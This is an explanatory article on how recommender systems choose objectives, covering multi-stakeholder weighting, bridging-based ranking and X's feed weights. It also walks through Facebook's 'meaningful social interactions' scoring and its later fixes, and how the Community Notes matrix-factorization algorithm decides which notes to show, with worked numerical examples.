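# Multi-stakeholder objectives and bridging-based ranking as alternatives to principal-only rewards

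## Who a reward counts, and four ways to count more people

A recommender chooses and orders items for each user, such as social media posts, videos, songs, hotels or loans. Every recommender needs an objective, a formula that scores the expected results of showing an item. Operators usually build the formula from results that they or their users care about, such as clicks, viewing time or sales. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Multi-stakeholder objectives and bridging-based ranking are proposals to give some weight to other people too, such as the musicians whose songs compete for a place in a playlist, or the half of a country that a popular post insults.

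Researchers had studied sellers' profits and similar side interests for years before the name "multistakeholder recommendation" appeared in 2017. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) report in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that researchers still evaluate recommenders almost only by what they do for the person who receives the recommendations. Bridging-based ranking, by contrast, comes from the debate about social media and politics. Ovadya (2022) proposed it in *Bridging-Based Ranking* as a way for platforms to reduce division.

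### How a recommender ranks

In the textbook form that Castells and Jannach (2023) give in *Recommender Systems*, f(u, i) is the utility of item i for user u, and the system shows u the item with the highest value:

best item for u = arg max over i of f(u, i)

A feed shows the N items with the highest score f instead of just one. Nearly all the disputes are about how to define f. In GroupLens, a news recommender from 1994, f was the rating the software expected the user to give. Later systems rely more on recorded behaviour, which is noisier evidence of what people like, since a person can buy something and then dislike it.

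X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so outsiders can follow the steps there. The software first gathers candidates. According to X, some are posts from accounts that the user follows, and others come from a search across the whole platform. A model then predicts, for every candidate, how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

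score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(report) × P(report) + …

X published its weights in August 2026. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Suppose the model gives a photo of a sunset a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. A post mocking a politician, with a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.21 and ranks above the photo, whether the replies are thanks or abuse. If the model also gives the mocking post a 0.1% chance of a report, its score drops by 0.234 to −0.024.

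The weights matter a great deal and are easy to change. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) records that the reply weight was 13.5 in the code X released in 2023, and that the additive form has not changed since. With that older weight, and ignoring reports, the jibe would have outscored the sunset by about three to one instead of two to one.

After scoring posts, X limits how many a user sees from one author, as Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* explains, and filters some posts out. Outsiders can inspect only part of this filtering. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not use the code to evade them.

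Operators then test changes with A/B tests. They give a new version of the ranking to a random share of users, compare those users with everyone else on some metric, and keep the version that does better. Jannach (2022) reports in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* that such tests last from a few weeks to several months. Customer retention, one of Netflix's main metrics, is awkward to use because it is already high, so detecting an effect requires very large samples.

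The operator's metric therefore affects both the weights and the choice between versions. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, treat these as separate levels of optimization. A new term in the score can be rejected at either level. Even if a term helps outsiders as its designers hoped, the operator can still drop it because retention fell during the test.

### Principals and non-principals

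The principal is the party a system exists to serve and whose metric or approval supplies the reward. A non-principal is anyone the system affects but whose welfare is not part of the reward. A principal-only reward includes only outcomes the principal cares about.

Principal and non-principal are roles, and the same person can hold either. In search advertising, Google's system ranked advertisers by their bid multiplied by a quality score. According to Burke and Abdollahpouri (2017) in *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation*, this ordering was meant to maximize the search engine's expected revenue. If the quality score is simply the chance of a click, an advertiser who bids $2 and has a 3% chance is worth 6 cents each time the ad appears, while one who bids 50 cents and has an 8% chance is worth 4 cents. The $2 ad wins, although the user is far more likely to click the other one. The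 formula counts the user's clicks but not her welfare, so she is a non-principal. She is the principal when she opens a film site that ranks films by the rating it expects her to give.

Engagement-based feeds fall between the two. Ovadya and Thorburn grant that engagement (clicks, likes, replies, shares, time spent) is often an effective proxy for what people want, but it can also encourage misleading or outrageous material. Strictly speaking, the operator is the principal of such a feed, and users benefit to the extent that their clicks reflect their interests.

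Burke and Abdollahpouri call a system neutral towards a party if it is not designed to maximize that party's utility, which makes "neutral" close to "non-principal". An ordinary online shop may be neutral towards its suppliers. Etsy, a marketplace for artisans, needs to attract and keep sellers, so it has a reason not to be neutral towards them. It might prefer lists that mix new and established sellers.

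Burke and colleagues group the parties by how they relate to the system. Recipients get the recommendations. Providers create or back the items. Upstream parties contribute to items without supplying them, and downstream parties are affected by what recipients choose. The table adapts their example of a music service.

| Party | In music streaming | What they want | What an operator could measure |
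|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Listener | Enjoyment, wellbeing | Ratings, reviews, sharing |
| Provider | Artist or label | Income, a larger market | Revenue, exposure |
| Upstream | Songwriter | Income, recognition | Royalties, playlist inclusion |
| Downstream | Concert venue | Income, a well-planned schedule | Ticket and merchandise sales |
| Operator | Streaming service | Income, loyal customers | Revenue, retention |

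Other stakeholders are third parties, who never interact with the system but have an interest in it or are affected by it. Burke and colleagues give the example of a government agency that polices hiring discrimination and therefore has a stake in how a job site ranks vacancies. Society at large is also a third party.

Jannach gives an everyday example of parties whose interests conflict. On a hotel-booking site, guests want a suitable room, owners want to appear in front of likely guests, and the site earns a commission, which gives it a reason to recommend slightly more expensive hotels. The site may also have to guarantee every hotel some exposure, because owners who get no bookings will eventually leave. The operator is then counting the owners' interests for its own reasons. This still changes the ranking, but probably only as much as is needed to keep owners from leaving.

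Operators seldom discuss such trade-offs in public. Spotify acknowledges that commercial considerations, including the cost of content, may influence some of its recommendations, and Burke and colleagues consider even that much openness rare in the industry.

### Four forms of objective

Let u₁(i), u₂(i) and so on be the value of item i to different groups, and let h(i) be the harm it does to people outside those groups.

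The simplest way to count more people is a longer weighted sum:

V(i) = w₁u₁(i) + w₂u₂(i) + … − λh(i)

The weights w set how much each group matters, and λ is the amount of value that offsets one unit of harm. Profit can be added as another term. Jannach cites a study of two profit-aware strategies that raised earnings from cross-selling without much loss of accuracy. Because the terms are summed, a gain in any of them can offset a loss in another, so enough enthusiasm in one group can outweigh any loss in another group. Somebody also has to choose λ, and no choice is neutral, since leaving harm out means setting λ to zero.

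A cap takes harm out of the trade:

maximize w₁u₁(i) + w₂u₂(i) + … subject to h(i) ≤ b

Harm up to the limit b carries no penalty, but no amount of approval can make up for harm above it. Such a limit on a secondary metric is a guardrail, and a guardrail on the expected amount of a measured harm is a harm budget. An operator can apply the budget to each item or to the average over everything the system shows.

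A designer who worries about small groups can maximize the value to whichever group does worst:

maximize min{u₁(i), u₂(i), …}

Group size doesn't affect the result of this formula, so a group of 5%, if the designer has included it, has the same power to hold an item back as a group of 60%. The formula also needs values on a common scale, which is a strong requirement when the groups are, say, listeners and songwriters.

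Diverse approval is approval of an item by people who usually disagree with each other. It is the best-known tool of bridging-based ranking, but bridging is broader. Ovadya and Thorburn define the goal as an increase in "mutual understanding and trust across divides", which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A system is bridging to the extent that its choices about what people see cause progress towards that goal. Because this definition depends on a system's effects, inspecting the formula can't settle whether a feed is bridging. Diverse approval is a signal that may accompany bridging, though Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that the evidence for this is limited. They also stress that diverse approval does not require agreement on the facts, so a reader can approve of a post from the other side and still think it wrong.

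They describe diverse approval in words and leave the formula open. If a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the shares of two opposed groups that approve of item i, both of these fit the description:

D(i) = min{a₁(i), a₂(i)} or D(i) = a₁(i) × a₂(i)

The minimum is the worst-off-group rule applied to approval, with people grouped by how they disagree. Identifying these groups is a large part of the work. Polis, a public consultation tool that Taiwan has used for digital policy, lets participants vote on each other's comments. It sorts voters into two to five clusters by their voting patterns and highlights comments with support across the clusters. Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections to posts, places raters on a continuous scale instead of in clusters.

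### Three posts under five rules

Suppose a feed has room for one more post and three to choose from. Group A makes up 60% of users and group B 40%, and the two usually disagree. Harm is a score from 0 to 1 for the damage a post does to people in neither group. All the numbers are invented. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in A | 90% | 60% | 48% |
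| Approval in B | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Harm to outsiders | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total approval | **0.58** | 0.54 | 0.488 |
| Total approval minus harm (λ = 1) | 0.48 | **0.49** | 0.478 |
| Total approval, harm at most 0.02 | out | out | **0.488** |
| Lower of the two groups' approval | 0.10 | 0.45 | **0.48** |
| Product of the two groups' approval | 0.09 | **0.27** | 0.24 |

Total approval weights each group by its size, so post 1 scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Post 1 wins because most of the majority group approves of it, even though nine in ten members of B do not.

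When the objective includes a penalty for harm, the winning post depends on the penalty's weight, λ. Post 1 wins when λ is below 0.8, post 2 wins between 0.8 and 1.3, and post 3 wins above 1.3. Raising the cap on harm from 0.02 to 0.05 would also change the result, because post 2 would then be allowed and would win. An operator can therefore truthfully say that its objective "includes harm" and still show any of the three posts.

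The two versions of diverse approval also disagree about posts 2 and 3. Group A's approval is 12 points lower for post 3 than for post 2, and group B's is 5 points higher. The minimum rises from 0.45 to 0.48, so that rule ranks post 3 higher. The product falls because it also depends on the size of A's loss. Both rankings are defensible, but a designer who uses the minimum has decided that the better-off group's losses do not matter until it becomes the worst-off group, as A does in post 3.

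The harm cap and the worst-off-group rule both choose post 3, but they protect different people. Suppose there were a post 4 that 70% of A and 65% of B like, with harm of 0.30 to outsiders. It would have the highest total approval (0.68), the highest minimum (0.65) and the highest product (0.455), so it would win under both versions of diverse approval. Only the rules that contain h(i) would reject it. A post 5 that 95% of A and 5% of B like, with no harm to outsiders, would pass any cap and be chosen over post 3 because its total approval is higher (0.59), so the cap does not protect group B.

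Post 4 has real counterparts. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that some people on the left and some on the right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and a post that appeals to this prejudice does, in a sense, bridge them. Diverse approval counts only people who rate posts, and even if members of the minority do rate, that may not help much. If they are 5% of each group, their objections lower each group's approval by at most five percentage points, and a method that looks for a few large clusters may never identify them as a separate group.

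Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may need extra constraints for this reason, and the forms can be combined. Of the five posts, a cap of 0.02 removes posts 1, 2 and 4, and choosing the remaining post with the higher minimum leaves post 3. But someone has to decide that outsiders should be protected by a constraint, and quantify the harm they suffer.

### Whose welfare, and by what measure

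Whose welfare counts and how to measure it are separate questions, and a proposal can get one right and the other wrong. Burke and colleagues separate a party's goals from the measures that stand in for them. A music service that adds artists to its objective has decided that their welfare counts, but it still has to choose between exposure and revenue as the measure. The choice matters because an artist can get a lot of exposure and earn very little from it.

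Bridging has a harder version of the same difficulty. A platform that has decided to count both political camps could measure success by how often people see posts from the other side, but Ovadya and Thorburn warn that such indiscriminate exposure may make relations worse. It could measure diverse approval, but this might just promote puppy videos. Or it could use a common survey measure of affective polarization, which asks users to rate their feelings towards each of the two main parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and takes the difference. This may also miss something important, since Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence.

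The problem is worse for outsiders, because they leave no ratings. In the feed on X, harm to someone who never sees a post lowers its score only if the model expects a viewer to report, mute or otherwise object to it. The harm row in the example gives exact values, but a real operator would have to estimate them from surveys, complaints or a classifier, all of which have errors. Small errors could change the ranking. At λ = 1, post 2 leads post 1 by only 0.01, so if post 2's true harm were 0.07 instead of 0.05, post 1 should have had the place.

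## Facebook's 2018 change to its feed and its tests of value-based ranking

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed, the main scroll of posts on the site, to rank for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The company said this would make time on Facebook better for users. Outsiders know a lot about what followed because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Journalists who read the documents usually report the direction of an effect but seldom its size, which limits what anyone can conclude from Facebook's tests.

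### The well-being research and the points system

Ginsberg and Burke (2017), two researchers at Facebook, explained the reasoning for the change in *Hard Questions* a month earlier. They argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In one experiment at the University of Michigan, some students had to spend ten minutes just reading Facebook, while others had to post or talk to friends there. By the end of the day, the readers' mood was worse than that of the other group. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The link was stronger for exchanges with close friends, and broadcasting status updates alone was not linked to these improvements.

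These findings are reasonable support for helping friends talk to each other. They are much weaker support for rewarding comments in general.

Mosseri (2018), then the head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The feed would favour posts that prompt discussion and would put friends and family above publishers and businesses, whose reach might fall. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

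*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) found that the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. Some employees thought the two motives were aligned. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," one said in a training video.

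The team had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction deserved. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also looked at past experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more original posts people would write in response. The weights for the first half of 2018 were:

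| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as "love" or "angry"), or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for some event replies.) "Significant" meant roughly five different words or more, or a photo or video in a message or reshare. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the closeness of the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers:

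MSI of a post = sum over its interactions of (points × closeness)

Suppose interactions from friends get full weight. A wedding photo with 40 likes and 4 hearts from friends earns 40 + 4 × 5 = 60 points. A news link on which strangers trade seven five-word insults earns 7 × 30 × 0.3 = 63. The formula does not distinguish an insult from a congratulation of the same length.

A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had run three tests of the new scale on some users before launch, at various strengths. She denied that it was a "sea change", saying that the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

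### How the measure came to reward divisive posts

The change did fairly well at first by the company's own metrics. Hagey and Horwitz describe tests from August 2018 in which time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz, drawing on an internal note from November 2019, reports gains in revenue and in time spent looking at the feed. The two accounts seem to conflict on time spent, perhaps because the first covers the whole platform and the second only the feed.

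The gains were uneven. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones, and by the end of September the company was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were now the ones that spread. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments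 also got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and sites.

A provocative post attracts comments, each worth up to 30 points, so the feed shows it to more people, some of whom also comment. Publishers can see which of their posts do well and produce more like them. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that political parties in Europe had done this. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

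Each piece of this evidence has a weakness. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13%, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the formula. Parties that run negative campaigns have a reason to blame Facebook for them. The analysis of comments and clicks shows only a correlation. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, rejected the idea that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He is right about that, but the narrower claim that the points gave people a reason to post divisive material still holds. Parties in several countries and a large publisher described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists reached the same conclusion about its effect on politics and news. In a December 2019 report obtained by CBS News, a Facebook researcher wrote that many things that generate engagement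 "leave users divided and depressed".

### Changing the weights

Facebook first relied on demotion, which lowers a suspect post's score after the formula has calculated it. This often failed. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, gives the example of posts with scores as high as a billion, which stayed at the top of a feed even after Facebook halved their scores. BNN Bloomberg describes an internal report from October 2019 on posts that the algorithms had amplified hundreds of times. If the formula multiplies a post's reach by 300 and a demotion then removes 90% of it, the post still has 30 times its original reach, which is a good argument for correcting the formula itself.

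Facebook gave up the least when it corrected the weight of the "angry" reaction. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing the reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook first cut its weight to 1.5 points and then, in the autumn of 2020, to zero. According to Nieman Lab, the data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Staff had also considered 0.5 points, and Metz quotes a planning document in which they asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. A Facebook spokeswoman, Dani Lever, told the Post that the company was still working to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of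 angry reactions.

Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero was a mild remedy. The reaction no longer raised a post's score, but it didn't lower the score either, and an angry comment could still earn the post 30 points.

Data scientists also proposed removing "downstream MSI". This part of the formula raised a post in one person's feed if the model expected people further along the chain of reshares to comment on or share it. Ana might see a post because of the argument it was likely to start among friends of her friends. In early tests on posts about politics and health, reducing this term also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for the reduction in the spread of false content or for any drop in use of Facebook.

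Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had decided that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics. According to Iyer, who had worked at Facebook on the platform's effects on society, the company eventually stopped optimizing political posts for comments and reshares, and reduced the effect of both on everything else.

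### The "bad for the world" test

These remedies adjusted the points for recorded behaviour. In 2020 Facebook also tried ranking posts by users' survey answers, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020). The company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict whether users would rate other posts bad, called its output P(Bad for the World), and moved posts with a high value down the feed.

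A simple way to write such a rule is:

new score = old score × (1 − d) if P(bad) > t, and the old score otherwise

The threshold t sets how many posts the rule affects, and d sets how far they fall. In the first version d was large. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. For the second version the engineers demoted a larger set of posts less strongly, in effect lowering both t and d. More of the objectionable posts stayed in the feed, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

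Roose and colleagues do not report how much sessions fell, so the size of the trade-off between reducing this content and keeping people on Facebook is unknown. A real drop in use is plausible. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent experiment in which hiding toxic posts for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube reduced both time spent and advertising views. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the Times's sources had no authority over such decisions. Roddy Lindsay, a technology entrepreneur, argued in The Information that training algorithms on surveys had enormous promise and that Facebook should accept a short-term loss to pursue it.

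In November 2020, a few days after the US presidential election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to another value-based signal, the secret scores Facebook already gave news publishers for the quality of their journalism. The change made large mainstream publishers more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep it, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of platform integrity, said that Facebook had always meant it to be temporary.

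Managers considered effects on publishers as well as lost use. Facebook built a detector for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments, and used it only in groups. Two people who knew of the discussions told the Times that the policy team had objected to using it on pages because it would mainly affect right-wing publishers there. Rosen denied that politics was the reason. He said the detector could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could exploit it by flooding a page with toxic ones. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin contrast internal documents with the company's general denial that it had withheld feed changes because of their effect on one party.

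### Ranking comments by diverse approval

Bridging, which Facebook tested on comments, is the only one of these remedies with a reported gain in use. The work began with a 2020 internal study of comments, cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). The study found that content that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than content with a politically uniform one. Its language was more helpful and respectful, and there was less engagement with bullying comments. This was only a correlation, but Facebook then ran experiments that ranked comments higher if they received positive engagement from different kinds of users.

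*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) summarizes the results from the leaked documents. People saw less polarizing content and fewer bullying comments, and fewer comments broke the site's rules. Users described political comments with diverse positive engagement as "healthier" and "good for the community". Views of comments rose by 0.69%, a large increase for a platform of Facebook's size. The company added the signal to its comment ranking in 2021.

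This result is encouraging, but it covers only comments. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A naive form of bridging put links from better sources at the top, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. In a feed, an article about abortion competes with recipes, which will usually score higher on diverse approval. Comments under the article compete only with each other, so the problem is probably smaller there. Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to take topic into account when a system ranks items on many topics.

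It is unclear whether Facebook still uses the signal. *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, an undated explanation for users from Meta (formerly Facebook), mentions a comment's relevance to the post and its popularity among all viewers, but does not present these as the full list of signals.

### A general method, and where MSI went wrong

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) use Facebook's attempt, among other examples, to describe how companies put values into recommenders. Designers first identify a concept, such as clickbait or healthy conversation. They then find a procedure that recognizes instances of it, usually a model trained on human labels. Finally, they adjust the system. They can add the concept to the training objective, change the ranking of individual items, or favor product changes that improve a measure of the concept when deciding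 what to launch.

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) develop this into a fuller method in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. They draw on the experience of those among them who worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, but the process they describe is not any one company's. Their example is a news service that wants more political diversity. Its designers first look for ways the idea could backfire. They then ask raters whether a set of articles contains constructive contributions from several perspectives, and train a model on the answers. After an A/B test, the staff have to negotiate over any loss in other metrics. If they launch the change, they set a guardrail so that other teams can't undo it by accident. They keep checking whether the articles are more diverse and whether readers are becoming more tolerant, which is the ultimate goal.

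The 2022 paper treats nearly every metric as a proxy for the value behind it. It also warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people know something important depends on it. MSI had both problems, and it was only a proxy even before any publisher reacted to it.

Ginsberg and Burke's evidence was strongest for exchanges between close friends, but the formula also gave points to arguments between strangers, at 30% of the full rate. Many users in Facebook's survey placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends, yet a reshare with a few words of text earned 30 points. The survey asked people about feedback they gave and received, so it provided little information about how a quarrel in the comments affects other readers or the people it insults. Jenna Burrell of the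 research institute Data & Society made a related criticism to CNN, saying that the document on the weights does not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. To the extent that the team chose weights by how many new posts an interaction would prompt, it was measuring something Facebook needed, whether or not it made anyone's life better.

Goodhart's law then made the gap wider, as publishers and parties learned what the formula paid for.

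Facebook's monitoring worked rather well. Its surveys found a drop in quality within months, and its researchers had identified the incentive by the end of the year. The rule for acting on these findings was weaker. Zuckerberg would remove downstream MSI more widely only if MSI itself did not fall much, so the company was using the faulty measure to decide whether to repair it. A separate measure of well-being, with its own guardrail, would have given staff something to weigh against the loss in MSI. Outsiders could not judge the result, because Facebook had published no data on well-being outcomes when Stray and colleagues wrote in 2021.

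Survey-trained signals are the method's main alternative to points for behaviour. Only a small fraction of users ever answer a survey, so the operator trains a model on their answers and predicts what every user would say about every candidate post. The prediction then enters the score like any other term:

score = Σ w(a) × P(user does a) + v × P(user would give answer s)

Here a stands for an action such as a like, and v is negative if s is "bad for the world". MSI instead used its survey to help choose fixed weights w for actions, so a comment counted the same whether or not the reader was glad to have seen the post. YouTube uses satisfaction surveys in its recommendations, and Facebook has asked people whether posts were "worth your time". Gizmodo's directory of the leaked documents lists the launch of a signal based on that question for political posts.

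Unlike an ordinary satisfaction survey, a question about the world also lets users object on behalf of other people. But the people harmed may not be among those who answer, and respondents may give the answer that makes them look good. Stray and colleagues (2022) add that predicted answers are themselves proxies and operators have to keep comparing them with real ones.

The 2021 paper's broader criticism is that companies fix problems one at a time, and only the ones their designers happen to notice. It recommends involving the people affected before the objective is settled, and describes a food delivery charity that did this. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted by Borda count, in which an option gets more points the higher a voter ranks it. The resulting algorithm distributed food better, and the participants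 considered it fair. Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people about its weights but gave none of them a vote. A vote would have been much harder to organize at Facebook, because someone would have had to decide who speaks for a Polish voter, a small publisher or a person who doesn't use Facebook.

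## Community Notes: how the scoring algorithm finds agreement across a divide

Community Notes applies the same principle as Facebook's tests of diverse approval. Outsiders know those tests only from leaked summaries, but X publishes the Community Notes code, notes and ratings, so anyone can recompute the scores. The task is also narrower than ranking a feed, because the algorithm only determines whether readers see each proposed correction to a post.

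### From counting votes to modelling them

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If the resulting score is high enough, X shows the note under the post to everyone. Contributors are anonymous and must earn the ability to write notes. In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*, four of the designers, including Baxter and Coleman, explain that X has no button for promoting or demoting a single note. Staff can switch off the whole system, or act against a note that breaks the platform's rules.

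The pilot first used a supermajority rule, under which a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. A large group of like-minded people can satisfy such a rule by itself. For example, if 18 raters from one political camp like a note and two from the other camp dislike it, the note has 90% approval and passes.

The designers therefore tried several other methods, including variants of PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. They chose matrix factorization, which predicts each rating from a few numbers learned for each rater and each item. They also used only the ratings of notes, not likes or other activity on the platform, so that the algorithm could run entirely on public data.

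### The model

The algorithm predicts how contributor u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of contributors to rate notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's intercept. It is positive for a generous rater and negative for a harsh one.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. Each is a single number above or below zero. Their product raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.
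- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the note's ratings that the other terms do not explain. This is the note's score.

In a film recommender, the product of the user and item factors would be the valuable part because it predicts which people will like which films. Community Notes uses this product to account for people's leanings, then judges the note by what remains.

The software learns all these numbers together by minimizing

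loss = Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ_i(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f(f_u² + f_n²)

The squared differences are the prediction errors. The other terms, called regularization, penalize large values so that small amounts of data don't produce extreme estimates. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter's staff introduced the algorithm, sets λ_i at 0.15 and λ_f at 0.03. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), an independent description, gives the same values.

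In the 2022 version, X showed a note if i_n was at least 0.40, labeled it "not helpful" if i_n was −0.08 or below, and labeled it "needs more ratings" if i_n was in between. The display threshold is still typically 0.40, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), which members of X's team co-wrote.

### A worked example

Suppose that μ is 0.3, that every rater's intercept is zero, and that there is no regularization. Eight contributors with a viewpoint of +1 rate a note helpful, and two with a viewpoint of −1 rate it not helpful. The predictions match the ratings exactly if

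0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2i_n = 1, so i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5. Average approval is 80%, but the note's score of 0.2 is only half of what it needs, so it stays hidden. The table compares this note with three others.

| Eight raters at +1 | Two raters at −1 | Average rating | Slant f_n | Score i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rate it 1 | Both rate it 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
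| Six rate it 1, two rate it 0 | Both rate it 1 | 0.80 | −0.125 | 0.575 | Yes |
| All rate it 1 | Both rate it 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Yes |
| All rate it 1 | Both rate it 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |

Two of these notes have the same average rating of 0.80, but X would show only the one whose support comes from both sides.

With raters at just +1 and −1, the score is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus μ. Each side counts for half, however many raters it has. This differs from the two versions of diverse approval in the three-post example, which used the minimum and the product of the two groups' approval. Strong support on one side can partly make up for weak support on the other, but the midpoint has to reach 0.7 here, so a note fails if either side's average rating is below 0.4, even if the other side unanimously approves.

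Real raters have many different viewpoints, which can be plotted along the bottom of a graph, with their ratings of a note up the side. For each note, the software fits a straight line through the points. The slope of the line is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero, minus μ, is i_n. Selvam and colleagues found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. This can happen because a low rating at one end of the graph can tilt the line and raise its height at viewpoint zero.

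The example takes the raters' viewpoints as given, but the software has to learn them too. Two people who usually rate the same notes the same way end up with similar values of f_u. Which side is positive is arbitrary.

### How regularization holds notes back

Suppose ten raters at +1 all rate a note helpful, and nobody at −1 has rated it yet. Without regularization the score is undetermined, because any i_n and f_n that add up to 0.7 fit the ratings perfectly. With regularization, the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the total penalty is smallest when five-sixths of the 0.7 goes into the slant. This gives f_n = 0.58 and i_n = 0.12, so the note stays hidden. Wojcik and colleagues chose the larger penalty on intercepts because they preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones, which could have damaged Twitter's reputation.

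Regularization also holds back notes with few ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, show this by taking each rating and subtracting μ, the rater's intercept and the viewpoint product. If d is what remains and n is the number of ratings, then, with the note's slant held fixed,

i_n = (sum of d over the note's raters) / (n + λ)

If λ = 2, an invented value, and every rating leaves d = 0.5, a note with five ratings scores 2.5/7 = 0.36 and is hidden. With ten ratings, it scores 5/12 = 0.42 and X shows it, although the raters are no more enthusiastic than before.

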